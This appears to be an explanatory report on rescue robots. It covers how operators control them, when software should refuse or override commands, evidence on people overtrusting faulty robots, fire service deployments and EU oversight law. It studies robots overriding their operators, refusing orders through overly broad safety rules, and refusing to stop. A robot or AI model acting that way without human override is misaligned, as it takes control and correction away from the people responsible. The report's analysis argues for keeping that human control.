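| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
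| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts significantly increased the area explored and reduced workload compared with both alternatives, although participants did not trust the robot more. In the group's earlier simulation, Jiang and colleagues found that novices' help made no significant difference. Better timing may be one reason help was more useful here.

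Both versions of the alert respond to poor progress, so neither would warn the operator about a robot walking briskly towards a ditch. They address the complaint about robots that stop unnoticed, but not the request for warnings about dangerous ground.

### Corrections in both directions

The Brisbane missions show people correcting robots, and the interviews suggest that robots should sometimes correct people. Operators and robots each lack some information. The operator knew that the playground rocks could trap a foot, but the robot's coarse map did not show this. Software with the same map has no grounds to refuse if the operator sends a robot into the rocks, but it may have good grounds to refuse a ramp that is too steep for the robot, because it can measure the tilt.

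The operators caused the rollovers in the cave by overriding the software, which is the strongest hint in the study that a refusal might help. But the account of the rollovers comes from one interview, and the paper doesn't describe the terrain or the commands that tipped the robots. It also doesn't say whether the operator or the software chose the steep ramp in Mission 3, so we cannot tell which of them the observer's emergency stop corrected.

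More fundamentally, the experiment measured what happens without the operator's interventions, but it had no condition in which a robot refused an operator's command. It also had no condition with manual driving alone, so it cannot show how many operator errors the autonomy prevented. Both operators were experts on the team's own system. A firefighter with an hour's training would probably add less and might make more mistakes for the software to catch.

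### Field autonomy since the contest

Robots now work alone for longer in some difficult places, but people still step in to protect them. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) describes three autonomous missions by a legged robot on Mount Etna. The robot finished one without help. In the other two, operators briefly intervened four and three times to keep the equipment safe.

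Reliability problems still take up much of the operator's time. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports field tests of a team of different robots for lunar exploration, which ended in February 2025. The study put the operator's workload at 78.2 percent, and troubleshooting made up about a fifth of it. Technical faults kept the team's Spot robot idle for almost a third of the mission.

DARPA has since run a contest in which robots find and assess casualties. In *Challenge Event 1*, DARPA announced that the second phase would require full autonomy. DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes two lanes for the final, one of them scored on how well the machines work with medics. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that a University of Maryland team won the final with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. The scenario was a tornado strike on an open-air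 market, with 54 simulated casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements.

Little of this has reached the robots rescuers can buy. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a report on a robot deployment at a real industrial emergency, notes that commercial robots lag significantly behind research robots in functions that assist the operator. A fire service buying a robot today may get less autonomy than CSIRO's operators had in 2021.

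## Robots that decline a command and say why

The operators in Brisbane wanted their robots to warn them about dangerous ground. A robot that understands spoken orders could also decline an order, give its reason and let the operator reply. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes an early demonstration at Tufts University with a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### A robot at the edge of a table

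The robot sits and stands when a person tells it to. When the person tells it to walk forward, it replies that it can't, because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot says "Okay", but it starts walking only when the person gives the order again.

The two refusals come from different parts of the software. The first time, the software accepts the order and starts its routine for moving one metre. The routine checks the sonar, finds no surface ahead and fails, and the software stores the reason. The second time, the software rejects the order without trying, because the stored fact triggers a chain of three rules: moving a metre with no support ahead may harm the robot, anything that may harm someone or something is unsafe, and the robot is free not to do what is unsafe.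 The first rule allows exceptions, so a promise to catch the robot can lead the software to accept the order.

When a robot refuses a command, "no support ahead" is a more useful reply than "unsafe" because it gives the operator a fact to check or act on, rather than only the robot's verdict.

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The table shows how they apply to a rescue order, "open that door and search the room behind it", with illustrative reasons for declining.

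| Condition | Question | Possible reason to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot have a routine for this? | Its routine covers lever handles but not round knobs |
| Ability | Can it physically do it? | The gripper motor has failed |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it now? | It is relaying the radio signal to another robot |
| Authority | Does this person have the right to order it? | The incident commander has reserved the door for a fire crew |
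| Permissibility | Would it break a safety rule? | The door is hot, and opening it could feed a fire |

The Tufts software gives supervisors the authority to issue ordinary orders and reserves certain others for administrators. A rescue team might, for example, let only an officer order the robot to switch off its collision guard. Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes another demonstration, in which the robot refuses because the speaker doesn't have the right relationship to it. In a third, a person orders the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows isn't solid. A rescue operator would face the same problem with a hanging sheet of plastic.

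Briggs and Scheutz present these laboratory demonstrations as a proof of concept. They had not yet tested the system with users, and had written the explanations for each kind of failure by hand. Nobody can catch a robot inside a collapsed building, but an operator might truthfully say that the crew has it on a rope, and the robot would have to take the operator's word for it, as the Nao did. A spoken order also includes a goal that the software can check, whereas a joystick command gives only a speed and a direction, so the software has to work out where the movement will lead.

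A more basic problem with the safety rule is that it covers any possible harm, however unlikely or slight, and almost every movement through rubble could do some harm. A rescue robot needs a rule that also depends on how likely the harm is and what the consequences of refusing would be.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a command is harmful, *L* the loss if the robot obeys a harmful command, and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking a good one. Obeying costs *p* × *L* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusing is therefore better when:

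p > C / (C + L)

If a wrong refusal wastes 30 seconds and carrying out a harmful command would waste 270, the threshold for refusing is a 30/(30 + 270), or 10 percent, chance that the command is harmful. This calculation assumes that a correct refusal wastes no time. In practice, the operator still has to find another route, so the true threshold is slightly higher.

As with software that detects overload, *p* depends partly on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 1 command in 200 is harmful, and that the software detects 95 percent of harmful commands but also wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. Out of 10,000 commands, 50 are harmful, and the software blocks an average of 47.5 of them along with 497.5 of the 9,950 good ones. Only about 9 percent of its 545 refusals are correct, so refusing is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about ten times *C*.

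The loss of a robot would easily meet that condition if a wrong refusal wasted only half a minute. But wrong refusals also frustrate the operator. An operator who gives six commands a minute would get six or seven refusals in a 20-minute search, and on average fewer than one would be right. The crew would probably switch the check off, as Idaho's operators could with their collision guard.

Changing one number at a time shows which improvements would help most.

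| Case | Refusals that are right | Refusing pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 harmful, 95% detected, 5% false alarms | 9% | 10.5 × *C* |
| Same, but 100% detected | 9% | 10 × *C* |
| Same, but 1% false alarms | 32% | 2.1 × *C* |
| Same, but 1 in 10 harmful | 68% | 0.5 × *C* |

Detecting every harmful command would barely change the result, because nearly all the wasted refusals come from good commands. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as does checking commands only where mistakes are common, such as on a steep slab but not on level floor. Nobody has published how often rescue operators give harmful commands, so a team would have to estimate the rate from its own exercises.

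### Why a pause passes more easily than a takeover

The loss from a mistaken refusal, *C*, depends on the form the refusal takes. A mistaken takeover might waste a minute while the operator regains control and gets their bearings. A mistaken pause might waste three seconds, if the robot holds still, shows its reason and then obeys unless the operator changes the command. If a harmful command would lose five minutes, the formula gives a threshold of 60/360, or about 17 percent, for the takeover and 3/303, or about 1 percent, for the pause. An alarm that is right 9 percent of the time therefore justifies the pause but not the takeover.

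That comparison overstates the benefit of the pause, which prevents harm only if the operator uses it to spot the mistake. If operators correct half of their harmful commands during a pause, while a takeover prevents all the harm, the robot should obey below about 2 percent, pause between about 2 and 27 percent, and take over above that.

If a harmful command would waste half an hour of searching instead of five minutes, the 9 percent alarm would justify a takeover. Half the harmful commands would still get through the pause, so pausing would lose about 81 seconds on average, compared with about 55 for a takeover.

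The idea of two thresholds comes from office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz derives the thresholds from the value of each possible outcome, so they change with the situation. For instance, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require stronger evidence before acting. Users could set the thresholds themselves, and a rescue team could do the same for each mission.

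The same mathematics applies to a robot, but a robot's mistakes can be more serious. If LookOut opened an unwanted calendar window, the user could close it. If the user ignored its question, the question went away and nothing happened. A robot that gets no answer has to either carry out the doubtful command or stay where it is, and each could cause harm.

### What a robot can learn from orders

An operator's order is evidence of what the operator wants, as well as something to check against the threshold. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse a robot that tries to infer a person's preferences from their orders and then does whatever best satisfies those preferences. Only the person knows the preferences, but the robot and the person share the same goal.

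In the model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a rescue robot, these might include the area searched, the risk of tipping and the battery power used. The robot can measure the features but has to learn the weights. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, according to this formula:

probability of an order ∝ e^(value / β)

The larger β is, the more erratic the person. If one route is worth 3 and the other 1, a person with a β of 0.5 orders the better one 98 percent of the time, while a person with a β of 2 orders it 73 percent of the time.

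Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the best robot also always obeys, which is the best policy only when the person never makes a mistake. The proof covers a simplified case in which each decision has no effect on the next. An erratic person's orders leave more room for improvement but reveal less about what the person wants, so the gain comes slowly.

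The result depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose an operator holds the robot still against a wall to listen for tapping, but the software has no feature for listening. The robot would then treat the order as a pointless delay and is likely to override it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Birmingham's speed-based controller had a gap of this kind, because it gave no value to stopping to read a hazard sign.

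A trial period can help detect whether a robot's model is missing something. A robot with a sound model should nearly always follow the first order it receives, because it has no evidence yet that the person makes mistakes. The simulated robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether its model would have led it to obey each one, considered alone. If the answer was often no, the robot treated its model as incomplete and kept obeying. A rescue team could run this check during training, although it might miss a feature that matters only in a real collapse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

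The person in this model also sees the situation as fully as the robot does, so the model doesn't cover the operator in the truck, who makes a mistake because they can't feel the tilt.

### The guide-dog model

A guide dog refuses to step into the road when it sees a car that its handler can't. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the dog as a model for machines that override an instruction to prevent harm, and mentions remotely driven robots as one application. *Intelligent Disobedience* (Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi, 2023) had already proposed the approach for preventing failures caused by the operators of such robots.

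The Tufts robot judged one order at a time. Mirsky also wants the machine to consider where a series of orders is leading. The method has five steps, which can be applied to a robot that trails a cable, like those at Fukushima:

1. The robot has a standing objective, which is to stay recoverable.
2. It works out what the operator wants at the moment, which is to reach the next floor.
3. It infers how the operator plans to get there, with a wide turn on the stair landing.
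4. It checks the plan against both objectives and finds that the turn would take it over its own cable.
5. It suggests a tighter turn, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the command.

Each joystick movement in this example is harmless, so a safety check that covers only the next half metre would not trigger until the tracks were almost on the cable. The robot can warn the operator earlier if it correctly infers the operator's plan, but if it infers the wrong plan, it will object to a turn the operator never meant to make.

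Mirsky assumes that the person and the machine have fully aligned objectives, and recommends starting with cooperative settings where this simplification is reasonable. Rescue is cooperative too, but its priorities can change within a minute. If the camera shows a moving hand beyond a slab, the crew may be willing to risk the robot to reach the person. Software that still puts the robot's recovery first would then be working against the people it is supposed to help, even though its reasons for refusing would be consistent. An operator needs a quick way to tell the robot that losing it is now acceptable.

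Mirsky raises other difficulties. It is unclear who is responsible when a machine overrides a person and something goes wrong. A refusal that contradicts the operator's intuition may reduce trust even if it is right, and someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey as a way around its safeguards. Mirsky therefore wants human designers to keep control of the limits within which the machine may decide.

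### Would people accept a mistaken refusal?

An explanation protects the operator from a bad refusal only if the operator is willing to question it. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, people did not question a robot that was leading them the wrong way out of a building. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

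The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back, away from the marked exit they had come in through. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The lead researcher, Paul Robinette, told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still obeyed when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

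The same group found that people tolerated a robot's errors much less online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. Reported trust fell by 53 percent when the robot had performed badly, and people who distrusted it generally chose not to use it the second time. The smoke and alarm may explain the difference, but so may the presence of a physical robot already pointing the way. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from this line of research, says the experiments left many factors unexplored.

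The pilot tests for the maze study suggest that people may also go along with a faulty robot because they do not recognize the failure. Some participants followed the robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was. When it repeatedly drove into a wall, participants did not understand that it had failed. An operator could similarly mistake a refusal caused by a faulty tilt sensor for caution.

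None of these people were operators. Robinette and colleagues stress that evacuees can't affect what the robot does and can only choose between following its directions and using their own judgement, whereas an operator can take control. Professionals may also be harder to persuade. In Drury and colleagues' experiment, the rescuer whose robot would not enter a hole remained certain that the robot would fit.

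*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a different set of experiments, which tested refusals directly. Participants watched a Nao robot finish building a red tower of soda cans, then told it to knock down towers of various colours. It knocked down the others without complaint but protested when someone chose the red tower, and it gave in only after repeated requests. Nearly everyone who had not saved the red tower for last sent the robot to a different tower when it first protested. Between a third and a half ended the task before the robot had run out of refusals. The effect also appeared with other robots and with written protests.

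The red tower was not dangerous, so these people gave up an order without any safety reason. They also had nothing at stake, and a firefighter looking for a casualty would probably insist for longer. Still, a mistaken refusal could end the search of a room because the operator assumes the robot has detected something.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the Georgia Tech team's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A robot that refuses a command should therefore show the measurement behind the refusal and how reliable that measurement is. A message such as "Pitch 40 degrees, sensor last checked this morning" lets a sceptical operator check the reading against the video and gives a trusting one a reason to do the same. Briggs and colleagues warn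 against robots that appear to accept a command but never carry it out, because people form a false picture of the robot and may stop trusting it when they find out. The same problem arises when a robot blends the operator's steering with its own and cancels a turn without telling the operator.

### Refusing to move and refusing to stop

A robot that refuses to move usually leaves the operator time to answer. If it refused to stop, any harm could get worse while the operator objected. The operator may also have a reason to stop it that its sensors cannot detect, such as a medic shouting that someone's hand is under the tracks.

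Under the threshold formula, if wrongly ignoring a stop command is ten times as bad as wrongly obeying one, the software should refuse only when it is more than 91 percent sure that stopping is harmful. An alarm from the detector in the earlier example would justify that much confidence only if more than a third of all stop commands were harmful, so on almost any mission the robot should stop when told to. Milli and colleagues, who argue for some disobedience, also cite research on machines that at least obey a command to shut down.

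Stopping is not always safe. A humanoid walking quickly may fall if it halts mid-step, and a drone will crash if its rotors stop. A robot that stops in a burning room keeps heating up, and one that stops in the only doorway may trap the crew behind it. A robot that stands still because it has refused to move poses the same risks.

Theoretical work has tended to leave out how conditions change while a robot refuses commands. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who can see which ones are harmful. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one, but gets nothing for reaching the goal. It can therefore keep gaining points in what the paper calls a safety trap, where no available action leads to the goal and the follower blocks harmful commands indefinitely. Hornig and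 Mirsky show that two players who both choose optimally will reach the goal if a safe route exists. But in their model a refusal changes nothing and the surroundings stay the same, though they acknowledge that real surroundings change. On a disaster site, the battery runs down and the fire spreads while the robot refuses one route after another.

A practical compromise is to let the software decide how the robot stops, but not whether it does. A humanoid finishes its step and then stands still, and a drone hovers. A robot in a doorway halts at once, reports that it is blocking the way out and offers to back up two metres. If the operator doesn't reply, the robot needs a default that the crew agreed on before the mission.

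Stopping a robot's motion is different from cutting its power. A power cut could have toppled WPI-CMU's frozen humanoid, which still needed its balance controller. A person may still need to cut the power when someone is caught in the machine or the software has failed. The power switch should bypass the software that decides on refusals, because a fault in that software could be the reason for pressing the switch.

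## What fire and rescue services use now

Fire services that own ground robots mostly drive them by remote control. Software keeps a four-legged robot on its feet or draws a map, but it rarely overrides the operator's commands. Overrides usually come from another person, such as a safety observer or the incident commander, who directs the whole emergency response.

### New York's four-legged robots

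The Fire Department of New York (FDNY) has two Spots, the same Boston Dynamics model that walked CSIRO's test course. One carries cameras and a sensor and the other has an arm, according to Petrillo's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*. Spot can work autonomously, but Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reported that firefighters would control these two remotely.

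The New York City Fire Department first used a Spot robot in an emergency when a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan in April 2023, killing one person and injuring five. Fire commissioner Laura Kavanagh said at a press event a week later that the robotics team happened to be training nearby (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). It arrived in about 15 minutes, just as first responders were leaving the building because it was unstable. The team sent in one Spot and two drones and flew a third drone overhead. The Spot's operator worked from the sidewalk, according to Newsday. Officials followed the video in the command center and on their phones, according to Gothamist's *Robot dog surveys damage at Lower Manhattan parking garage collapse* (2023).

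The robot fell soon after it entered the garage. *$75,000 FDNY Robodog Goes to Work, Falls Over Almost Immediately* (Harrison Dupré, 2023) describes a video in which it starts to climb the rubble, tips onto its side and lies still on a piece of concrete. The video ends before showing whether it got up without help. Boston Dynamics, the manufacturer, said that Spot can right itself, but this general claim doesn't establish whether the robot did so in the garage. The article also reports that the robot found the remains of the man who died.

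Kavanagh said that the robot was not made for rubble piles. It is mainly meant for hazardous materials work, and collapses are a secondary use. Software that refused commands to cross ground where a fall was likely might therefore have kept it out of the garage. The risk of a fall was probably worth taking, because the robot cost $75,000, the commanders had just ordered people out, and someone might still have been alive inside.

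Spot's balance software runs on board all the time. The operator chooses a direction and speed, and the software places the feet. Boston Dynamics' developer tools let a user reduce the distance the robot keeps from obstacles or switch off obstacle avoidance. Self-righting is a separate command. If the robot loses contact with its controller for longer than a set time, it is designed to sit down and cut power to its motors. This prevents a fall but leaves the robot where it is, which may be under a sagging floor. These details come from the manufacturer. The accounts of the garage don't include the settings the FDNY used.

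The two robots have had little use. In February, WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) counted the garage as their only emergency. A month later, McNabb's *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (2026) reported a second, a leak from a 24-inch steam main near Grand Central Station. A Spot approached the leak and collected thermal and environmental readings. These helped responders find the exact source, so repair crews could order the right parts.

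McNabb was covering a talk by Mike Leo of the FDNY, who wanted better ways to combine data from different robots, better sensors, stronger communications and artificial intelligence to help analyse the data. Nothing on the reported list would check the operator's driving. Leo also said many robots are still difficult to operate in demanding environments. He has since described the department's 14-year path to its programme in Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026).

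### A water cannon on tracks in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Fire Department uses the Thermite RS3 to fight fires. LAFD (2020) introduced it as the first robotic firefighting vehicle in the United States, able to pump 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) a minute. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* reports that it weighs 3,500 pounds (1.6 tonnes) and costs $300,000. The RS3 depends on an operator, despite that article's title. The operator can stand 900 feet (about 275 metres) away and watch feeds from four cameras, including one that shows where the water is going and another that detects heat to help find victims.

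Route Fifty (2020) reports that on the day of its debut, the RS3 was on its way to a demonstration when the department diverted it to a fire in a group of textile buildings. After three hours, firefighters were ordered out, and the RS3 pushed through the doors to fight the fire from inside.

Heat can keep even the Thermite RS3 out. In November 2023, a storage yard fire spread under a Los Angeles freeway. The manufacturer's account, Howe & Howe's *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023), says the RS3 could not safely enter the underpass for several hours, so firefighters held the fire back with hoses. Once the way was clear, the RS3 went in and dealt with flare-ups before the excavators arrived. The account does not indicate that software made the decision to wait.

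None of these descriptions mentions an obstacle stop or what the RS3 does if the radio fails. An obstacle stop would need an override, since the vehicle has a plow on the front and its first job was to push through doors. Lost-link behaviour is more pressing because a 1.6-tonne vehicle that keeps rolling for a second without a signal could crush a firefighter, whereas a shoebox-sized robot would only bump into something.

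### Operators in Kyiv

Ukrainian rescuers have more reason than most fire services to work from a distance, because Russian forces sometimes strike the same place again after rescuers arrive. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*, published in November 2026, profiles Inna Kovtun, who leads the robotics and drone team of Kyiv's State Emergency Service. The team's machines include the LUF-CRV, which lifts wrecked cars that block the way to a damaged building.

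Kovtun joined the new team in April 2025 as one of its first five female operators. She trained at the Austrian manufacturer LUF and then in Germany, and had to learn the technical basics. She calls robots "a support tool" and is convinced they will never replace people.

The profile treats the machines as equipment that skilled operators control, and doesn't describe any software that stops or corrects the operators. Because a second strike could force operators to run for shelter, it would be especially useful if the machine could do something safe without them, since a machine that has just lifted a car can't just let go.

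### Four German missions

The German Rescue Robotics Center has a task force of professional firefighters and researchers that works with the Dortmund fire brigade. Surmann, Daun and colleagues describe three missions in *Lessons from robot‐assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*. *Lessons from the Field* describes a fourth, at a chemical plant. Researchers, not firefighters, operated the ground robots in both missions that used them.

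| Mission | What people controlled | What software did | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory fire, Berlin, 2021 | Two pilots got a drone in and out through a roof opening, using a second drone's view from above | Took panoramas inside and built a 3D model | Fire had bent the hatches, and some were too narrow to fly through |
| Flood, Erftstadt, 2021 | Pilots inspected houses and vehicles with small drones | Built maps and 3D models | Responders new to robots did not use the ground robot or the larger drone |
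| Apartment fire, Essen, 2022 | Operators flew small drones and drove a tracked robot | Built a live 3D map around the tracked robot | Wi-Fi was good enough only about 70 percent of the time |
| Chemical plant, 2024 | Operators drove a tracked robot and its arm | Showed video and the position of the robot's joints | The research sensors and software had to stay behind |

The robot at Essen was a Telemax, the model from the KHG exercise, with added sensors and software. The 3D map let the operator see how close the robot was to a wall or a door frame. The robot could also drive itself to a chosen point, but the team left this function off because it doubted the controller would cope with loose ground. The tracks did tend to dig in on turns. On the first floor, a colleague kept the robot in sight most of the time and talked to the operator by radio. The second floor might not have been safe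 for people, so a drone filmed the robot from outside.

When the Wi-Fi dropped out, the operator could still drive the robot over a second, stronger radio link, but lost the map and other assistance just when driving was already harder. A guard that runs entirely on the robot could keep working during such a gap, but the operator might not receive its explanation and would see only that the robot had stopped.

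Operators at the chemical plant had to work without such help. Two weeks after a fire, the plant's staff discovered an explosive gas in a damaged reactor, and a shock could have set it off. Someone had to turn a valve by at least 45 degrees to let in an inert gas, but nobody could go within about 200 metres.

The team practised on a similar valve in another building. The Telemax could reach it by raising itself on its flippers, but the robot might have tipped over, so the team had the plant's workshop build an arm extension with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever without a precise grip, and the team fixed the tool firmly to the gripper so that it could not fall onto the reactor.

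The Telemax had a research module for mapping and driver assistance, but the module was not protected against the corrosive air and needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over that distance in time. The operators instead drove with the manufacturer's cameras and radio. They took about 10 minutes to cover the short distance to the valve, then opened it. A drone outside filmed a flow meter, which confirmed that the gas was moving.

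*Lessons from the Field* lists collision avoidance and guidance against tipping among the functions that would have helped, and says that without them the operators had to proceed with extreme caution. Collision avoidance would have needed careful design, because the robot had to touch the reactor's valve but nothing else. This time, extra caution, a rehearsal and a better tool made up for the missing functions, but they required preparation that a team searching for survivors may not have time for.

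Responders mainly asked the task force for information. Police in Berlin and Essen wanted images and 3D models for fire investigations. At Erftstadt, crews wanted maps and a warning if the broken edge of the ground moved. Comparing models from two days showed that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres, which threatened further collapses, and commanders pulled their crews back by 100 metres. Surmann and colleagues also mention a request for automatic planning of drone missions.

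Surmann and colleagues don't report that anyone asked for a robot that would refuse commands. This is weak evidence that responders don't want one, because responders often did not know what robots could do. Researchers had to suggest uses, and commanders who had seen robots in joint exercises were more likely to call for the robot task force.

### Who commands the robot

In the United States, the National Incident Management System gives the incident commander overall authority over the response, and gives a safety officer emergency power to stop an unsafe act without waiting for the commander's approval. This power is the closest thing in command practice to a justified refusal. It is narrow, and the commander knows who holds it. The system has no equivalent for a robot's software, so a robot can refuse commands only in the ways that its manufacturer built in and the crew leaves switched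 on.

New York's robotics team puts an officer between the operator and the commander. The officer leads the team, interprets what the robots find and reports it. An operator and an assistant handle the robot, and a data specialist manages the recordings. The German center's exercises have a longer chain of command. A firefighter commands the mission, another leads the group of ground robots, and each robot has an operator and a safety officer. Surmann and colleagues say that fitting robot teams into existing command structures needs more work.

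When a robot refuses a command, the operator may not have the authority to decide what to do next. The operator can choose another route around a slab, but may need the commander's approval to risk losing the only robot. If the request and the reply both pass through one officer, and each message takes 10 seconds, the operator waits 40 seconds for an answer. The crew can avoid that delay by agreeing, before the robot goes in, how much risk the operator may accept.

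### What the standard tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops test methods for response robots, many of which the standards body ASTM International publishes. In some tests, an operator repeatedly drives a robot over ramps, stairs, gaps or uneven blocks while testers record how many attempts succeed and how long they take. Others test the arm, the sensors and the radio. The tests generally set no pass mark, so each fire service decides what it needs. NIST also trains responders. *FDNY training other agencies how to respond to emergencies with drones, robots* (Carlo, 2025) covers an event that NIST hosted with the FDNY.

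These tests could show some of the drawbacks of refusals, since a robot that wrongly stopped on a passable ramp would take longer or fail an attempt. But they would give no credit to a robot that correctly refused a ramp that was too steep. A fair test would mix passable and impassable ramps that look the same on the operator's camera, and count both wrong refusals and failures to refuse.

The German center's contest, the DRZ Challenge, combines tasks based on the NIST tests into a mission at a chemical laboratory, with smoke, debris, doors and a valve. In a related league in 2021 and 2022, teams had to drive their robots through a course while equipment simulated a poor radio link. That comes closer to real conditions, although Surmann and colleagues note that in such competitions the developers operate the robots themselves.

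### The EU's rules for machines

Two EU laws affect how much authority a robot's software may have. They cover products sold or used in the EU, so they don't govern the robots at work in New York, Los Angeles or Kyiv.

The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines and replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It exempts machines specially designed for the military or the police, but not those for fire services. The European Commission's guide to the older directive says that firefighters' machines are covered even in countries where the fire service belongs to the armed forces. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a bomb-disposal robot sold to a fire brigade, because the manufacturer may have designed it for the police.

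Under both laws, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control or if no valid signal arrives within a set time. A robot that halts when the radio fails satisfies this rule, but one that drives itself back into range would have to meet the new regulation's requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which has a mode in which it can operate safely without an operator's constant attention.

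Such a machine must either work in a closed-off area or be able to detect people and obstacles that it could endanger. Few disaster sites can be closed off reliably, and a casualty covered in dust is hard to detect. Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, which alerts a remote supervisor to danger and lets them stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive. Taken literally, that would forbid a robot from driving back after losing its link to the operator, although a manufacturer might argue that the words "where relevant" permit this. The rule makes sense for a driverless machine in a quarry, where someone can walk over and fetch it.

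### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is failing
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
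- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties still allow a robot to refuse a command, such as one to climb a slab, as long as the operator can see why and can override the refusal. A takeover that the operator couldn't end would be much harder to defend, as would blending the robot's steering with the operator's in a way that cancelled a turn without telling the operator.

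Most of today's rescue robots probably fall outside Article 14, because their software is not high-risk as the Act defines it. AI is high-risk if, for example, it serves as a safety component in a product that needs an independent assessment under other EU law. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A guard that calculates a stopping distance from a fixed formula would not qualify, but one that uses machine learning might. Lawyers disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers software that stops learning before it goes on sale.

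The other route to high-risk status is a list of sensitive uses, which includes dispatching emergency services and sorting patients by urgency, but not driving a robot through a building. A robot that ranked casualties for medics could therefore be high-risk even if its steering was not. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research. This may cover some prototypes, but it is doubtful whether the exemption still holds when a fire brigade relies on one in a real emergency.

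The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and August 2027 for safety components. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Later negotiations also covered whether the Act should apply directly to machinery. A fire service buying a robot with a learned safety guard should therefore check the amended text rather than rely on the original dates.
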